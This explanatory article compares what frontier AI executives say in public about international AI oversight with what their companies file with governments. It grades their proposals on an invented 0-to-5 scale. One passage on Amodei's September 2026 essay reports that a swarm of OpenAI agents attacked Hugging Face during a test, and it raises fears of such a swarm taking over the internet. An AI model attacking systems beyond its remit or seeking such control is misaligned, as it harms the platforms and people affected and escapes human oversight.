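# What frontier AI companies tell governments in writing about global AI governance, compared with what their executives say in public

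## Executives' statements, company filings and how to compare them

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including its laboratory Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 some of their leaders have publicly called for international oversight of AI, which here means any arrangement above the national level that assesses, coordinates, inspects or limits AI development. The companies also answer government consultations, comment on draft rules and send proposals to international bodies. Much of this writing is publicly available, so anyone can check whether a company asks officials for the same things its chief executive asks for in public.

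It is easy to compare executives' statements with company filings badly. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need an agency for the most advanced AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House fifteen pages of proposals for a national AI strategy, signed by its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025). The proposals do not include such an agency.

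The contrast between the two texts is not enough to show that OpenAI supports an agency in public but drops the idea when it deals with people who could act on it. The texts are almost 22 months apart, and Altman's public position had changed in the meantime. In July 2024, he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and named the IAEA as one possible model, alongside ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names (Axios, 2024). The 2023 proposal also concerned only future systems above a certain level of capability. And the White House had asked for ways to keep America dominant in AI, which was a poor occasion to argue for world institutions. OpenAI's silence may still be significant, but testing that requires comparing texts from about the same date and considering what each was for.

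### Who writes each document, and for whom

An executive statement is a speech, interview, essay or public testimony that an executive gives in their own name. Its wide audience includes customers, investors, potential recruits and foreign ministers. No official has to act on it, and the company can later drop the idea without formally withdrawing anything. The 2023 proposal appears on OpenAI's website, but it counts as an executive statement because Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed it in their own names and did not address it to any public body.

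A formal filing is a document that a company submits to a public body in its own name. Policy staff and lawyers usually draft it for officials who are about to make a decision, so it tends to list things those officials have the power to grant. That alone makes global institutions less prominent in filings to a national ministry. Such a filing binds neither the company nor the government, but it can have practical influence because officials who are short of time may adopt a well-drafted paragraph.

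OpenAI wrote its March 2025 filing in response to a request for information (RFI), a notice in which a US agency invites written comments before it makes policy. The National Science Foundation published this notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), on February 6 on behalf of the White House science office. It preceded the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by March 15. Respondents had to declare that the government could reuse their text without attribution. The notice lists about twenty possible topics, including chips, data centers, copyright and procurement, with "international collaboration" second to last. Officials promised only to consider the comments.

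United Nations consultations have even less direct effect, but they are much more closely related to global AI governance. The main recent one was held for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the General Assembly set up in 2025 and that first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups could all send written inputs, according to the United Nations' page for the event. The portal accepted them until April 30, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and they were meant to help shape the first session. Neither the inputs nor the Dialogue, which exists for discussion, could bind any state.

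A submission from two civil society organizations, CCG and GNI (2026), reproduces the form that respondents filled in. Most of the questions allowed 300 words. Respondents could pick up to four priorities from seven themes, such as capacity-building, human rights and the interoperability of national approaches, but the themes did not include inspection or limits on development. However, Question 13 was about the role that the Dialogue could play "in advancing international cooperation on AI governance", which made it an obvious place for a company to propose a world agency.

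The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, begins its consultations with a "call for evidence". According to the Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), this consists of a document describing the planned initiative and, if needed, a questionnaire. Feedback periods usually last four weeks and most questionnaires stay open for twelve, according to the Commission's *Comment on EU policy and law*, and the Commission undertakes to consider the answers. It must also publish a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation. An opinion piece in Euronews (2026) argued that it should also publish summaries of stakeholder meetings and of consultations that go only to selected parties. Large companies may make their case most fully in those settings, so the published record can omit some of what they tell the Commission.

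Lobbying reports are a third record, separate from speeches and filings. US law defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to certain senior officials or to members of Congress and their staff about legislation, rules or policy. The exceptions are wide, and the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* lists them in full. They include speeches and articles for the public, testimony before a congressional committee, and replies to a notice in the Federal Register (the US government's official gazette) that go to the official named in the notice. OpenAI addressed its March 2025 filing to that official. People who say that a company's support for oversight "disappears in lobbying" and cite a response to a request for information are therefore using "lobbying" more loosely than the law does. However, exempt communications still count as lobbying activity when they support other contacts that are not exempt.

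What a company must then disclose is modest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) covers the quarterly report, in which a company gives:

- a code for each general issue area, and the specific issues, with bill numbers where there are any;
- the houses of Congress and the agencies that its lobbyists contacted;
- the names of the lobbyists;
- its spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000 once it reaches $5,000. This includes the share of its dues to trade associations (bodies that lobby for many member companies at once) that pays for lobbying.

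Lobbying filings do not have to include the position the company argued, so a reader can learn that a company lobbied on a bill and still not know whether it wanted the bill to pass.

The EU's equivalent, the Transparency Register, has the same gap. Companies name the EU files they have tried to influence, estimate what they spent and count the staff involved, according to the register's *Guidelines*. The register also shows their meetings with commissioners and other senior officials. It shows the consultations they answered only if they gave their registration number and agreed to publication. Companies supply most of this information themselves and are responsible for its accuracy. They can also list their position papers, which at least helps researchers find them.

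### What "an IAEA for AI" could mean

Much of the difficulty in grading executives' proposals comes from their references to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency dates from 1957 and is best known for safeguards, which are inspections to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under its Statute, which the Dutch government's legal database Overheid.nl reproduces, the agency applies safeguards to a state's own activities at that state's request, and to an arrangement between states at the request of the parties. Most states have accepted inspection because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges its members without nuclear weapons to do so.

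The agency's milder jobs include encouraging the exchange and training of scientists and setting safety standards. Its power over a state that breaks the rules is limited. It can take some measures of its own, but it must notify the UN Security Council, which has the main responsibility for peace and security, when a matter falls within the Council's competence (treaty text in FCDO (1958)).

An executive who asks for "something like the IAEA" may therefore mean inspectors, a standards office or a meeting place for experts. The reader can tell which only from the surrounding sentences, which are sometimes unclear.

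### The oversight scale

A grader needs to score speeches and filings on the same scale to compare them. The 0-to-5 scale below was created for this reference and has no official standing. The example sentences are invented.

| Step | What the speaker or company asks for | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No international element | "Congress should pay for more AI research at American universities." |
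| 1 | Shared information or scientific assessment | "Governments should fund a joint yearly report on what advanced AI can do." |
| 2 | Voluntary common standards | "Allied countries should agree on common safety tests that developers can choose to adopt." |
| 3 | A coordinating body without inspection powers | "A permanent international office should bring national AI regulators together and align their work." |
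| 4 | A body that inspects or verifies | "International inspectors should be able to enter large data centers and check which models companies train there." |
| 5 | Binding limits enforced between states | "A treaty should cap the size of training runs, with sanctions on states that allow larger ones." |

The grade reflects the strongest measure the text clearly asks for, whatever the author calls it. Careful graders can still disagree about borderline cases, as some of Altman's statements show.

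In the 2023 essay, he and his colleagues described an authority that could inspect systems and require audits, which is step 4. They also wanted it to be able to restrict deployment, and they suggested an agreement to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year. One grader could score these additions as step 5, while another could keep the essay at step 4 because it leaves open who would enforce anything against a state.

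Altman's speech in New Delhi in February 2026 is harder to classify. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI". The reference to the IAEA suggests step 4, but the word "coordination" suggests step 3. Under the rule above, the speech is a 3 because the reported remarks don't mention inspection.

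In a July 2026 op-ed, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and analyze risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". The standards alone would be step 2, but a standing forum that serves as "a governance mechanism over the labs" is at least step 3. Access that depends on following rules also implies that somebody checks. That would be step 4, though Altman did not describe the checking. Step 3 seems the fairest grade, with a note that it could be higher.

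The scale doesn't record which countries take part or what an agreement covers. Common tests among a dozen US allies and common tests among all states both count as step 2, although the politics are very different. Voluntary standards can cover the safety of AI models or the physical security of data centers, which serve different purposes. Both membership and subject belong in a note beside the grade.

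### Five possible results

With a public proposal in hand, the grader looks for it in the filing. There are five possible results.

The proposal is *repeated* if the company asks for the same kind of arrangement at the same step. It still counts as repeated if the company goes further in the filing than its executive did in public, and the two grades record the difference. The proposal is *weakened* if the company asks for an arrangement with the same purpose at a lower step, such as a coordinating office where the executive wanted inspectors, or adds conditions that the executive did not attach.

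*Replaced* means that the company's filing raises international matters but proposes something with a different purpose from what the executive called for. A chief executive might call for an agency to oversee dangerous AI, while the filing contains a plan to sell American AI systems to allied countries. A keyword search misses this result more often than any other. OpenAI's March 2025 filing does not mention the IAEA, but it proposes a "Compact for AI" among US allies, with some common standards to safeguard data centers. Someone who searched only for the agency would wrongly conclude that the filing had no international element.

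A proposal is *absent* if the filing contains neither the proposal nor a substitute for it. It is *opposed* if the company argues against it, or against any arrangement of its kind. A company can leave an idea out for mundane reasons such as lack of space, so it is a mistake to treat an absent proposal as opposed, though people often do. To record opposition, a grader needs a sentence in which the company objects.

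Lobbying reports alone cannot produce any of these results, because they do not have to include the company's position. They can show where a company spent its effort, but that information is of little use without a filing to compare it with.

### When silence means something

A missing proposal is informative only where a reader had reason to expect it. Several things bear on that.

A company's silence about international institutions means more if the forum asked about them. It would be striking in an answer to the UN's question 13. It is less so in a reply to the 2025 RFI, because respondents could choose among some twenty topics, though the White House did invite comments on international collaboration. In a European questionnaire about how to apply one article of an EU law, silence about a world agency is no evidence of the company's views.

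**How much space was there?** A 300-word limit is a good reason to leave out detail, but a 15-page limit is a weaker one, because naming an agency takes only a sentence. OpenAI used all 15 pages. When a company fills its allowance with other subjects, that suggests something about its priorities in that forum, but it doesn't show that the company has changed its mind.

When a chief executive signs a filing that omits his or her own proposal, the omission is hard to explain as anything but a choice. When a policy chief signs, as Lehane did for OpenAI, the omission may reflect a division of labor inside the company. The filing is still the company's official position, arguably more so than a speech. A trade association's members may disagree with one another, so its documents should never be treated as the filing of any single member.

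A fair comparison sets a filing against the executive's latest public statement before it, preferably from the same year. Altman gave his New Delhi speech eleven months after OpenAI's filing, so comparing the two can't show whether the company left out its chief executive's views in 2025. Of the statements above, the right one to compare with OpenAI's filing is the July 2024 op-ed, which described a US-led coalition and two alternative models. The compact among allies is much closer to that op-ed than to the 2023 essay.

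**Was the proposal conditional?** The 2023 essay proposed this regulation only for AI above a certain threshold. It also proposed that companies start voluntarily and individual countries follow, with the agency coming later. Someone who holds that view can consistently leave the agency out of a national filing while the threshold is unmet, but the condition explains less of the omission the nearer a company says it is to the threshold. Lehane told the White House that American AI was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). The essay's threshold was systems far beyond AGI, so the condition probably still explains the omission here.

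A proposal missing from a filing counts as absent whatever the reason, so these checks affect only how much a reader can infer from the absence. A reader can infer nothing from it if the forum never raised the subject or the executive had not yet spoken.

### An invented example

Suppose Marta Lind is the chief executive of a company called Halden AI. In September 2023 she tells a conference that "the world needs inspectors for the largest AI data centers", which is step 4 with no condition attached. In April 2025 she tells a newspaper that rival powers will not accept inspectors for the foreseeable future, and that she would now settle for common safety tests among allied countries, which is step 2.

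In October 2025 her government issues a request for information on AI policy, with a ten-page limit and one question about international engagement. Halden's policy director signs an eight-page reply. Step 2 applies again to one paragraph, which reads: "The government should agree on common safety tests with its allies."

A grader in a hurry compares the reply with the 2023 speech, because it is the most quoted, searches the reply for "inspect", finds nothing and records the verdict as "absent". A second grader reads the whole reply, finds the paragraph on safety tests and changes the verdict to "weakened", from step 4 to step 2. Under both verdicts, Halden seems to tell officials something different from what it tells the public.

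Both graders are wrong because they compared a 2023 speech with a 2025 filing. They should have compared the filing with Lind's newspaper interview from six months earlier, which contains the same proposal. Lind did retreat from inspection, but she had already done so publicly in that interview. A researcher may want to know why she retreated, but a difference between Halden's public statements and its filings does not explain it.

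If the reply had no paragraph on safety tests but were otherwise the same, the result would be "absent", and this time almost all the checks would count against Halden. The government had asked about international engagement, Halden had two pages to spare, and Lind had made her proposal six months earlier without conditions. The policy director's signature counts slightly in the company's favor but does not outweigh the rest. A reader could fairly say that Halden had left its chief executive's proposal out of a document where it belonged. To say that Halden opposed the tests, the reader would still need a sentence in which the company argued against them.

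## What executives have asked for in public since 2023

### 2023 to early 2025

Sam Altman first raised the idea of an international AI agency in Congress. On May 16, 2023, he asked a Senate subcommittee for a US agency to license the most capable models, with safety standards and independent audits. Later in the hearing he said the US should act first, but an effective system would have to be global. He cited the IAEA as a precedent and admitted that the idea sounded naive. The remark rates a 3 on the oversight scale because he described no inspectors.

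Six days later, Altman and two colleagues published an essay that did describe them. The essay scores a 4, higher than anything Altman has proposed since. By July 2024 he had returned to step 3, proposing a US-led coalition.

Leaders of the other five companies asked for very different things in this period:

- Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in October 2023 that the world should start with a scientific panel, then build an international safety research center, and perhaps one day have an IAEA-like body to audit AI systems (step 4). In February 2025 he again described a body like the IAEA, this time to monitor unsafe projects to build AGI.
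- Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wanted countries to recognize one another's safety certificates for AI, as they do for aircraft (June 2023, step 2).
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Senate for testing, auditing and a secure chip supply chain, all of them national measures (July 2023, step 0).
- Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told a summit in Britain that leading AI companies needed a "third-party referee" who could watch them and raise the alarm (November 2023, step 1).
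- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay for releasing AI models openly and proposed no international arrangement (July 2024, step 0).

### New Delhi and the coalition of democracies

Amodei began 2026 convinced that nobody could slow AI down. His January essay on the dangers of the technology, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), criticized people who had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He reasoned at the time that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on without restraint, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). He did want to keep advanced chips from China, to avoid giving "a giant boost to their AI industry", as SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him. An export ban affects other countries but doesn't put any AI development under international oversight, so the essay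 scores 0.

Altman's speech in New Delhi on February 19, already graded 3, was much more international in spirit. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he wanted his IAEA-like body to be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances". He also warned that centralizing AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". In the reported remarks, he did not specify the body's members or powers. He also did not make US leadership a condition, though he had done so in 2024 and would again in July. His wording, "We expect the world may need", is closer to a forecast than a request. He gave the speech only ten weeks before the UN stopped accepting written inputs for the Global Dialogue, so it is the right statement to compare with anything OpenAI sent there.

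Amodei published a far more detailed plan in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its domestic half would require a qualified third party to test any model above a certain threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Amodei based this proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft.

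The international half is a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that companies faced compatible standards and regulators could learn from each other. Amodei also wanted members to cooperate on defense, on policing misuse and on economic shocks. Countries would have to reject AI-powered repression to join, but each would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

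The plan rates a 2 because its strongest form of oversight between states is compatible standards. National governments would keep control of testing and the power to block releases. China would at first be outside the coalition and cut off from chips, although Amodei hoped the entire world would eventually join on the coalition's terms.

He came closest to the nuclear comparison when he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He wrote that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he thought it was too early to design them and didn't say whether they would be international.

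Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that this gets the nuclear precedent wrong. The non-proliferation treaty and the IAEA's safeguards had to cover rivals as well as friends, and rules have more legitimacy with states that helped shape them. The article grants that verification is hard outside the nuclear field. Negotiations on how to verify the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after the US rejected the draft. That concession matters a good deal for AI, because models are easier to copy and hide than uranium.

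### Three plans with the US in charge

By mid-July, Hassabis and Altman had published plans as well. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compares the three plans, which came out within five weeks. All three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. They wanted the US to lead and the rules to apply only to the most powerful models. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have. Amodei favored a federal agency that could block a release.

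Whether a "US-led body" is international depends on who belongs to it. An American regulator whose rules other countries copy is still a national regulator. Altman proposed a forum that foreign governments and companies could join, which has already been graded 3. Amodei's regulator is American, and his international element is still the coalition from June, so he stays at 2. Hassabis wanted one US-led set of standards instead of competing national ones. That rates at least a 2, and would rate higher if other governments helped run the body that certifies the models.

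Altman's forum and his New Delhi speech have the same grade but very different politics. He worried in February about one country controlling AI, but in July he wanted one country to lead the forum.

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the frontier companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers may have had the regulatory climate in mind. US officials had recently forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one model, and Anthropic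 had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls.

Altman associated himself with this letter, although it came from employees and is not an executive statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. "We helped participate in the language on that," he told reporters, according to a Bloomberg story that SmarterX quotes. A joint effort to develop tools would, on its own, be about step 1, so he asks less of governments by supporting the letter than he does with his forum.

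### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 12, Amodei called for the slowdown he had thought impossible in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He changed his mind more gradually than his January and September essays suggest. Constantin was already describing him in July as someone who had urged a coordinated pause.

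The plan has three parts:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because competitors face legal obstacles when they coordinate.
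3. The US and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

This plan belongs at step 2, common standards, although its inspection and limits could make it seem to rank higher. The inspectors would be independent organizations working inside individual companies, with no international body over them. The speed limits would be an agreement among companies in democracies, with some help from their governments, and would not bind any state. The standards would still go well beyond the compatible rules he wanted in June, because they would cover the pace of development itself. Puel says this was the first time a laboratory had committed to unilateral measures, and calls the measures modest.

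China appears only in the third part, which is the vaguest, but elsewhere in the essay Amodei sets a condition that matters more. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), the condition is that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Any longer slowdown would require China to slow down too, so Amodei has a stronger reason to want an agreement with Beijing than his cautious wording suggests. Bauschard objects that the essay doesn't define the "lead". If the US were ahead in models but China were ahead in factories or robots, it would be hard to tell how much slowing the condition permits.

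Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the plan, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis also backed the direction. Praising a rival's plan is weaker evidence of what an executive wants than proposing one, and it does not show which of the three parts each man accepts. However, this response is the only 2026 entry for Musk.

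### At the UN Security Council

Eleven days later, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The Council can impose obligations on UN members, so few audiences would have suited an executive who wanted an agency like the IAEA better.

Altman asked for three things, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026): international AI standards (step 2), "accurate and speedy" incident reporting (step 1), and secure channels for governments and companies to share news of safety incidents (step 1). He also said that governments accountable to their people should help make the most important decisions about AI.

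His requests were weaker in September, when he spoke to a body with real power, than in February, when he spoke at a conference. Both speeches were public, so the change does not show a gap between public speech and written filings. By late September, the New Delhi speech was an outdated guide to his position. The US government, which rejected global AI regulation that same week, was also present for the September speech.

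Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* lists four requests from Amodei: agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger systems for evaluation and verification, and international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents. The speech is a 2 because he clearly asked for common tests. The requests for a ban and for verification don't raise the score. A ban agreed between states could be binding, but it would forbid one use of AI and leave companies free to build models as powerful as they liked. Verification would be step 4 if it meant international inspectors, but in the Associated Press account that ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) carries, Amodei wanted leaders to work out how to verify what models can do, a problem they must solve before anyone can send inspectors.

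Both men also promised the Council that their companies would slow down when safety required it. ABC News noted that each company had released new models since the calls to pace frontier AI development began.

### The statements of November 30

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke out within hours of one another.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. In June, Amodei had asked only for government power over release.

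The international part is much shorter. Amodei restates the third part of his September plan as coordination between the US and China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he applauds the White House for steps toward an incident-reporting hotline with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found three policy requests in the passage on Chinese competition, all bills to tighten controls on chips. The essay still scores a 2 because Amodei renews the September plan, including joint work among democracies to govern the pace of AI. But all the new powers he describes would belong to the US government.

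Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. Like the 2023 essay, it counts as an executive statement, although it lists OpenAI as a third author. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the limits as something for AI laboratories to agree on.

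OpenAI presents the memo as a starting point for shared safety standards, which would count as step 2 if laboratories outside the US shared them. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, though a limit that "evolves" does leave the important number to be set later. The 2023 essay proposed an international authority along with its cap on AI capability, but the two principles of 2026 leave open who would enforce the limits.

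Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". The proposal is closer to step 2 than to step 5, even though the pact would include all the world's governments, because it attaches no limits, inspectors or penalties to the principle. The grade could rise if governments negotiate something firmer. The proposal also asks for much less than the monitoring body Hassabis described in February 2025.

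That week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". The remark has no international element, so it scores 0. Suleyman co-wrote proposals for international AI institutions in 2023, but he was running Inflection AI at the time, so the proposals are not evidence of Microsoft's position.

### Standards between countries, inspection within them

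The executives asked for tougher measures as 2026 went on, most of them national. Amodei asked for chip controls in January and a federal power to stop training runs in November, while his international requests reached step 2 in June and stayed there. When he and Altman called for global cooperation at the UN, they mainly meant common tests and a way to report incidents. In Amodei's plans, a US regulator or evaluators inside a company would do the inspecting. Limits on development would come from US law or an agreement among the companies. Only Altman, in his 2023 essay, and Hassabis, in remarks in 2023 and 2025, proposed inspection by an international body.

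If Anthropic asks officials for federal testing, chip controls and compatible standards among allies, its request matches what its chief executive has said in public, even if the filing never mentions a world agency. The same text from OpenAI in the spring of 2026 would have been weaker than Altman's speech in New Delhi, but after September it would have roughly matched what he told the Security Council.

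In the statements covered here, only Altman and Hassabis ask for an international agency modelled on the IAEA. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Smith and Suleyman (while at Microsoft) do not, so if filings from Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Microsoft don't mention such an agency, that doesn't contradict what their executives have said in public.

| Company | Date | Proposal | Grade | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
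| OpenAI | May 16, 2023 | Altman: US licensing, then something global with the IAEA as precedent | 3 | US acts first |
| OpenAI | May 22, 2023 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever: international authority that inspects and audits | 4 | Only for systems above a capability threshold |
| OpenAI | July 2024 | Altman: global coalition, with the IAEA as one possible model | 3 | US leadership |
| OpenAI | February 19, 2026 | Altman: "something like the IAEA" for coordination | 3 | World "may need" it |
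| OpenAI | July 2026 | Altman: international forum for standards and risk analysis | 3 | US leadership; access for those who follow the rules |
| OpenAI | September 23, 2026 | Altman: international standards, incident reporting, secure channels | 2 | None reported |
| OpenAI | November 30, 2026 | Altman and Brockman: shared limits on superintelligence | 2 | Proof of safeguards at each threshold |
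| Google DeepMind | October 2023 | Hassabis: scientific panel, research center, later an auditing body | 4 | "One day" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Hassabis: IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe projects | 4 | For AGI |
| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Hassabis: single body for testing standards and certification | 2 | US leadership |
| Google DeepMind | November 30, 2026 | Hassabis: endorses global pact on human control | 2 | None reported |
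| Anthropic | July 2023 | Amodei: US testing and auditing, secure chip supply | 0 | None |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | Amodei: keep advanced chips from China | 0 | None |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Amodei: coalition with compatible safety standards | 2 | Democracies first; members keep full sovereignty |
| Anthropic | September 12, 2026 | Amodei: common standards and speed limits, then talks with authoritarian states | 2 | Slow down by no more than the US lead over China |
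| Anthropic | September 23, 2026 | Amodei: common tests, verification, incident reporting, bioweapons ban | 2 | None reported |
| Anthropic | November 30, 2026 | Amodei: US law on pacing, coordination with China | 2 | Export controls stay |
| Microsoft | June 2023 | Smith: mutual recognition of safety certificates | 2 | None |
| Microsoft | Around November 30, 2026 | Suleyman: regulation in general | 0 | None |
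| Meta | July 2024 | Zuckerberg: open release of models | 0 | None |
| xAI | November 2023 | Musk: "third-party referee" to observe companies | 1 | None |
| xAI | September 2026 | Musk: backs the direction of Amodei's plan | 2 at most | Unclear which parts he accepts |

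## Company responses to the 2025 US AI Action Plan request

At least five of the six frontier AI companies replied when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. They answered the same notice by the same deadline, so readers can compare their filings with one another and with what their executives had said in public.

### What the White House asked for

The White House had already chosen its goal when it asked for "priority policy actions needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". It also wanted to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. In the notice, the National Science Foundation said President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked in January, had imposed such requirements.

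Companies could raise international oversight in their responses. The suggested topics included "risks, regulation and governance", "technical and safety standards" and international collaboration, and respondents could add others. They could submit up to 15 pages, and the deadline was March 15.

Sources disagree about how many comments the request received. The law firm Mintz reported 8,755 in late March (*Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*). The White House (2025) announced in April that it had published more than 10,000, and the online index kept by NITRD, the federal office that ran the request, contains 10,068.

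No official seems to have explained the difference of 1,313, but the most likely reason is that the lower figure covers only comments submitted through a government website. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* traces a similar number, more than 8,700 by March 18, to the Federal Register's site. The notice gave only an email address and a postal address, but the cover sheet on Williams (2025), *Comments of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance*, shows that it arrived through a web docket, so people could comment in at least two ways. The website's count would not have included emails and letters. NITRD also removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions before publishing, so the number received was higher than 10,068.

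### OpenAI's plan for an alliance of customers

OpenAI's most international proposals were about trade. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced American AI chips most of them could import. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, put fewer than 20 countries in the top tier, which had no cap. Lehane (2025) wanted to keep the tiers but let many more countries into the first:

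- Tier I would be for allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and were unlikely to let chips leak to rivals. They could buy as many chips as they liked.
- Tier II would be only for countries that had failed to stop chips from reaching China or its partners. They would face stricter security rules and have a clear route to promotion.
- Tier III would be China and a few countries aligned with it, which would get no access.

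Tier I membership could also require a country's data centers to do without Chinese equipment and refuse work for the armed forces of Tier III countries. Cybersecurity rules for these data centers would "ideally" be the same across all Tier I governments. Lehane's reasoning was openly commercial. He called the whole world, except China and its few allies, a "Total Addressable Market".

The "Compact for AI", in the same plan's chapter on infrastructure, was mainly meant to ease access to capital and supply chains among US allies and partners. Over time it could grow into a global network to compete with China's infrastructure alliances. The filing scores a 2 on the oversight scale because members would agree on some common standards to safeguard data centers and AI technology. Those standards are meant to protect American technology from theft, though, and the description doesn't suggest that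 they cover the danger a model could pose to the public.

OpenAI also asked the US government to represent American companies in the bodies that set safety and security standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. On copyright, it asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American firms. Lehane criticized the European Union for letting rights holders opt out of AI training, and the UK for considering the same thing. An international agency with powers over American companies might well provoke the same complaint, but Lehane did not make that argument, so the filing does not count as opposing an agency.

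Within the US, OpenAI asked for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. Companies would let officials see and test their models. In return, they would get classified warnings about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as the one proposed in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can override state laws. Meyer pointed out that OpenAI had been loudly calling for AI legislation a year or two earlier, and that most leading AI companies had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden.

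That reversal helps explain why OpenAI's submission did not propose an international agency. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing body and some form of global oversight. By March 2025, OpenAI no longer asked for compulsory oversight at either level, and it would have been odd to ask for a world regulator while trying to avoid an American one. The company had retreated from compulsory oversight in general, not specifically from international institutions.

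Altman's closest earlier statement is his July 2024 op-ed, which set out four tasks for a US-led coalition. The filing covers three of them at length: better security, more infrastructure and a policy of "commercial diplomacy". It has no counterpart to the fourth, which was to find new international models for setting norms on AI, with the IAEA and ICANN as possible examples. The result is "replaced", because OpenAI proposed a compact for building and protecting data centers and dropped the institution for safety norms.

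The omission is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities in March 2025. The two texts are less than eight months apart, the White House had listed international collaboration as a topic, and it was very receptive to the op-ed's main condition, American leadership. The omission is weaker evidence that OpenAI had abandoned the idea, because Altman had only suggested models to think about, he did not sign the filing, and, most importantly, he returned to the idea in New Delhi the following year.

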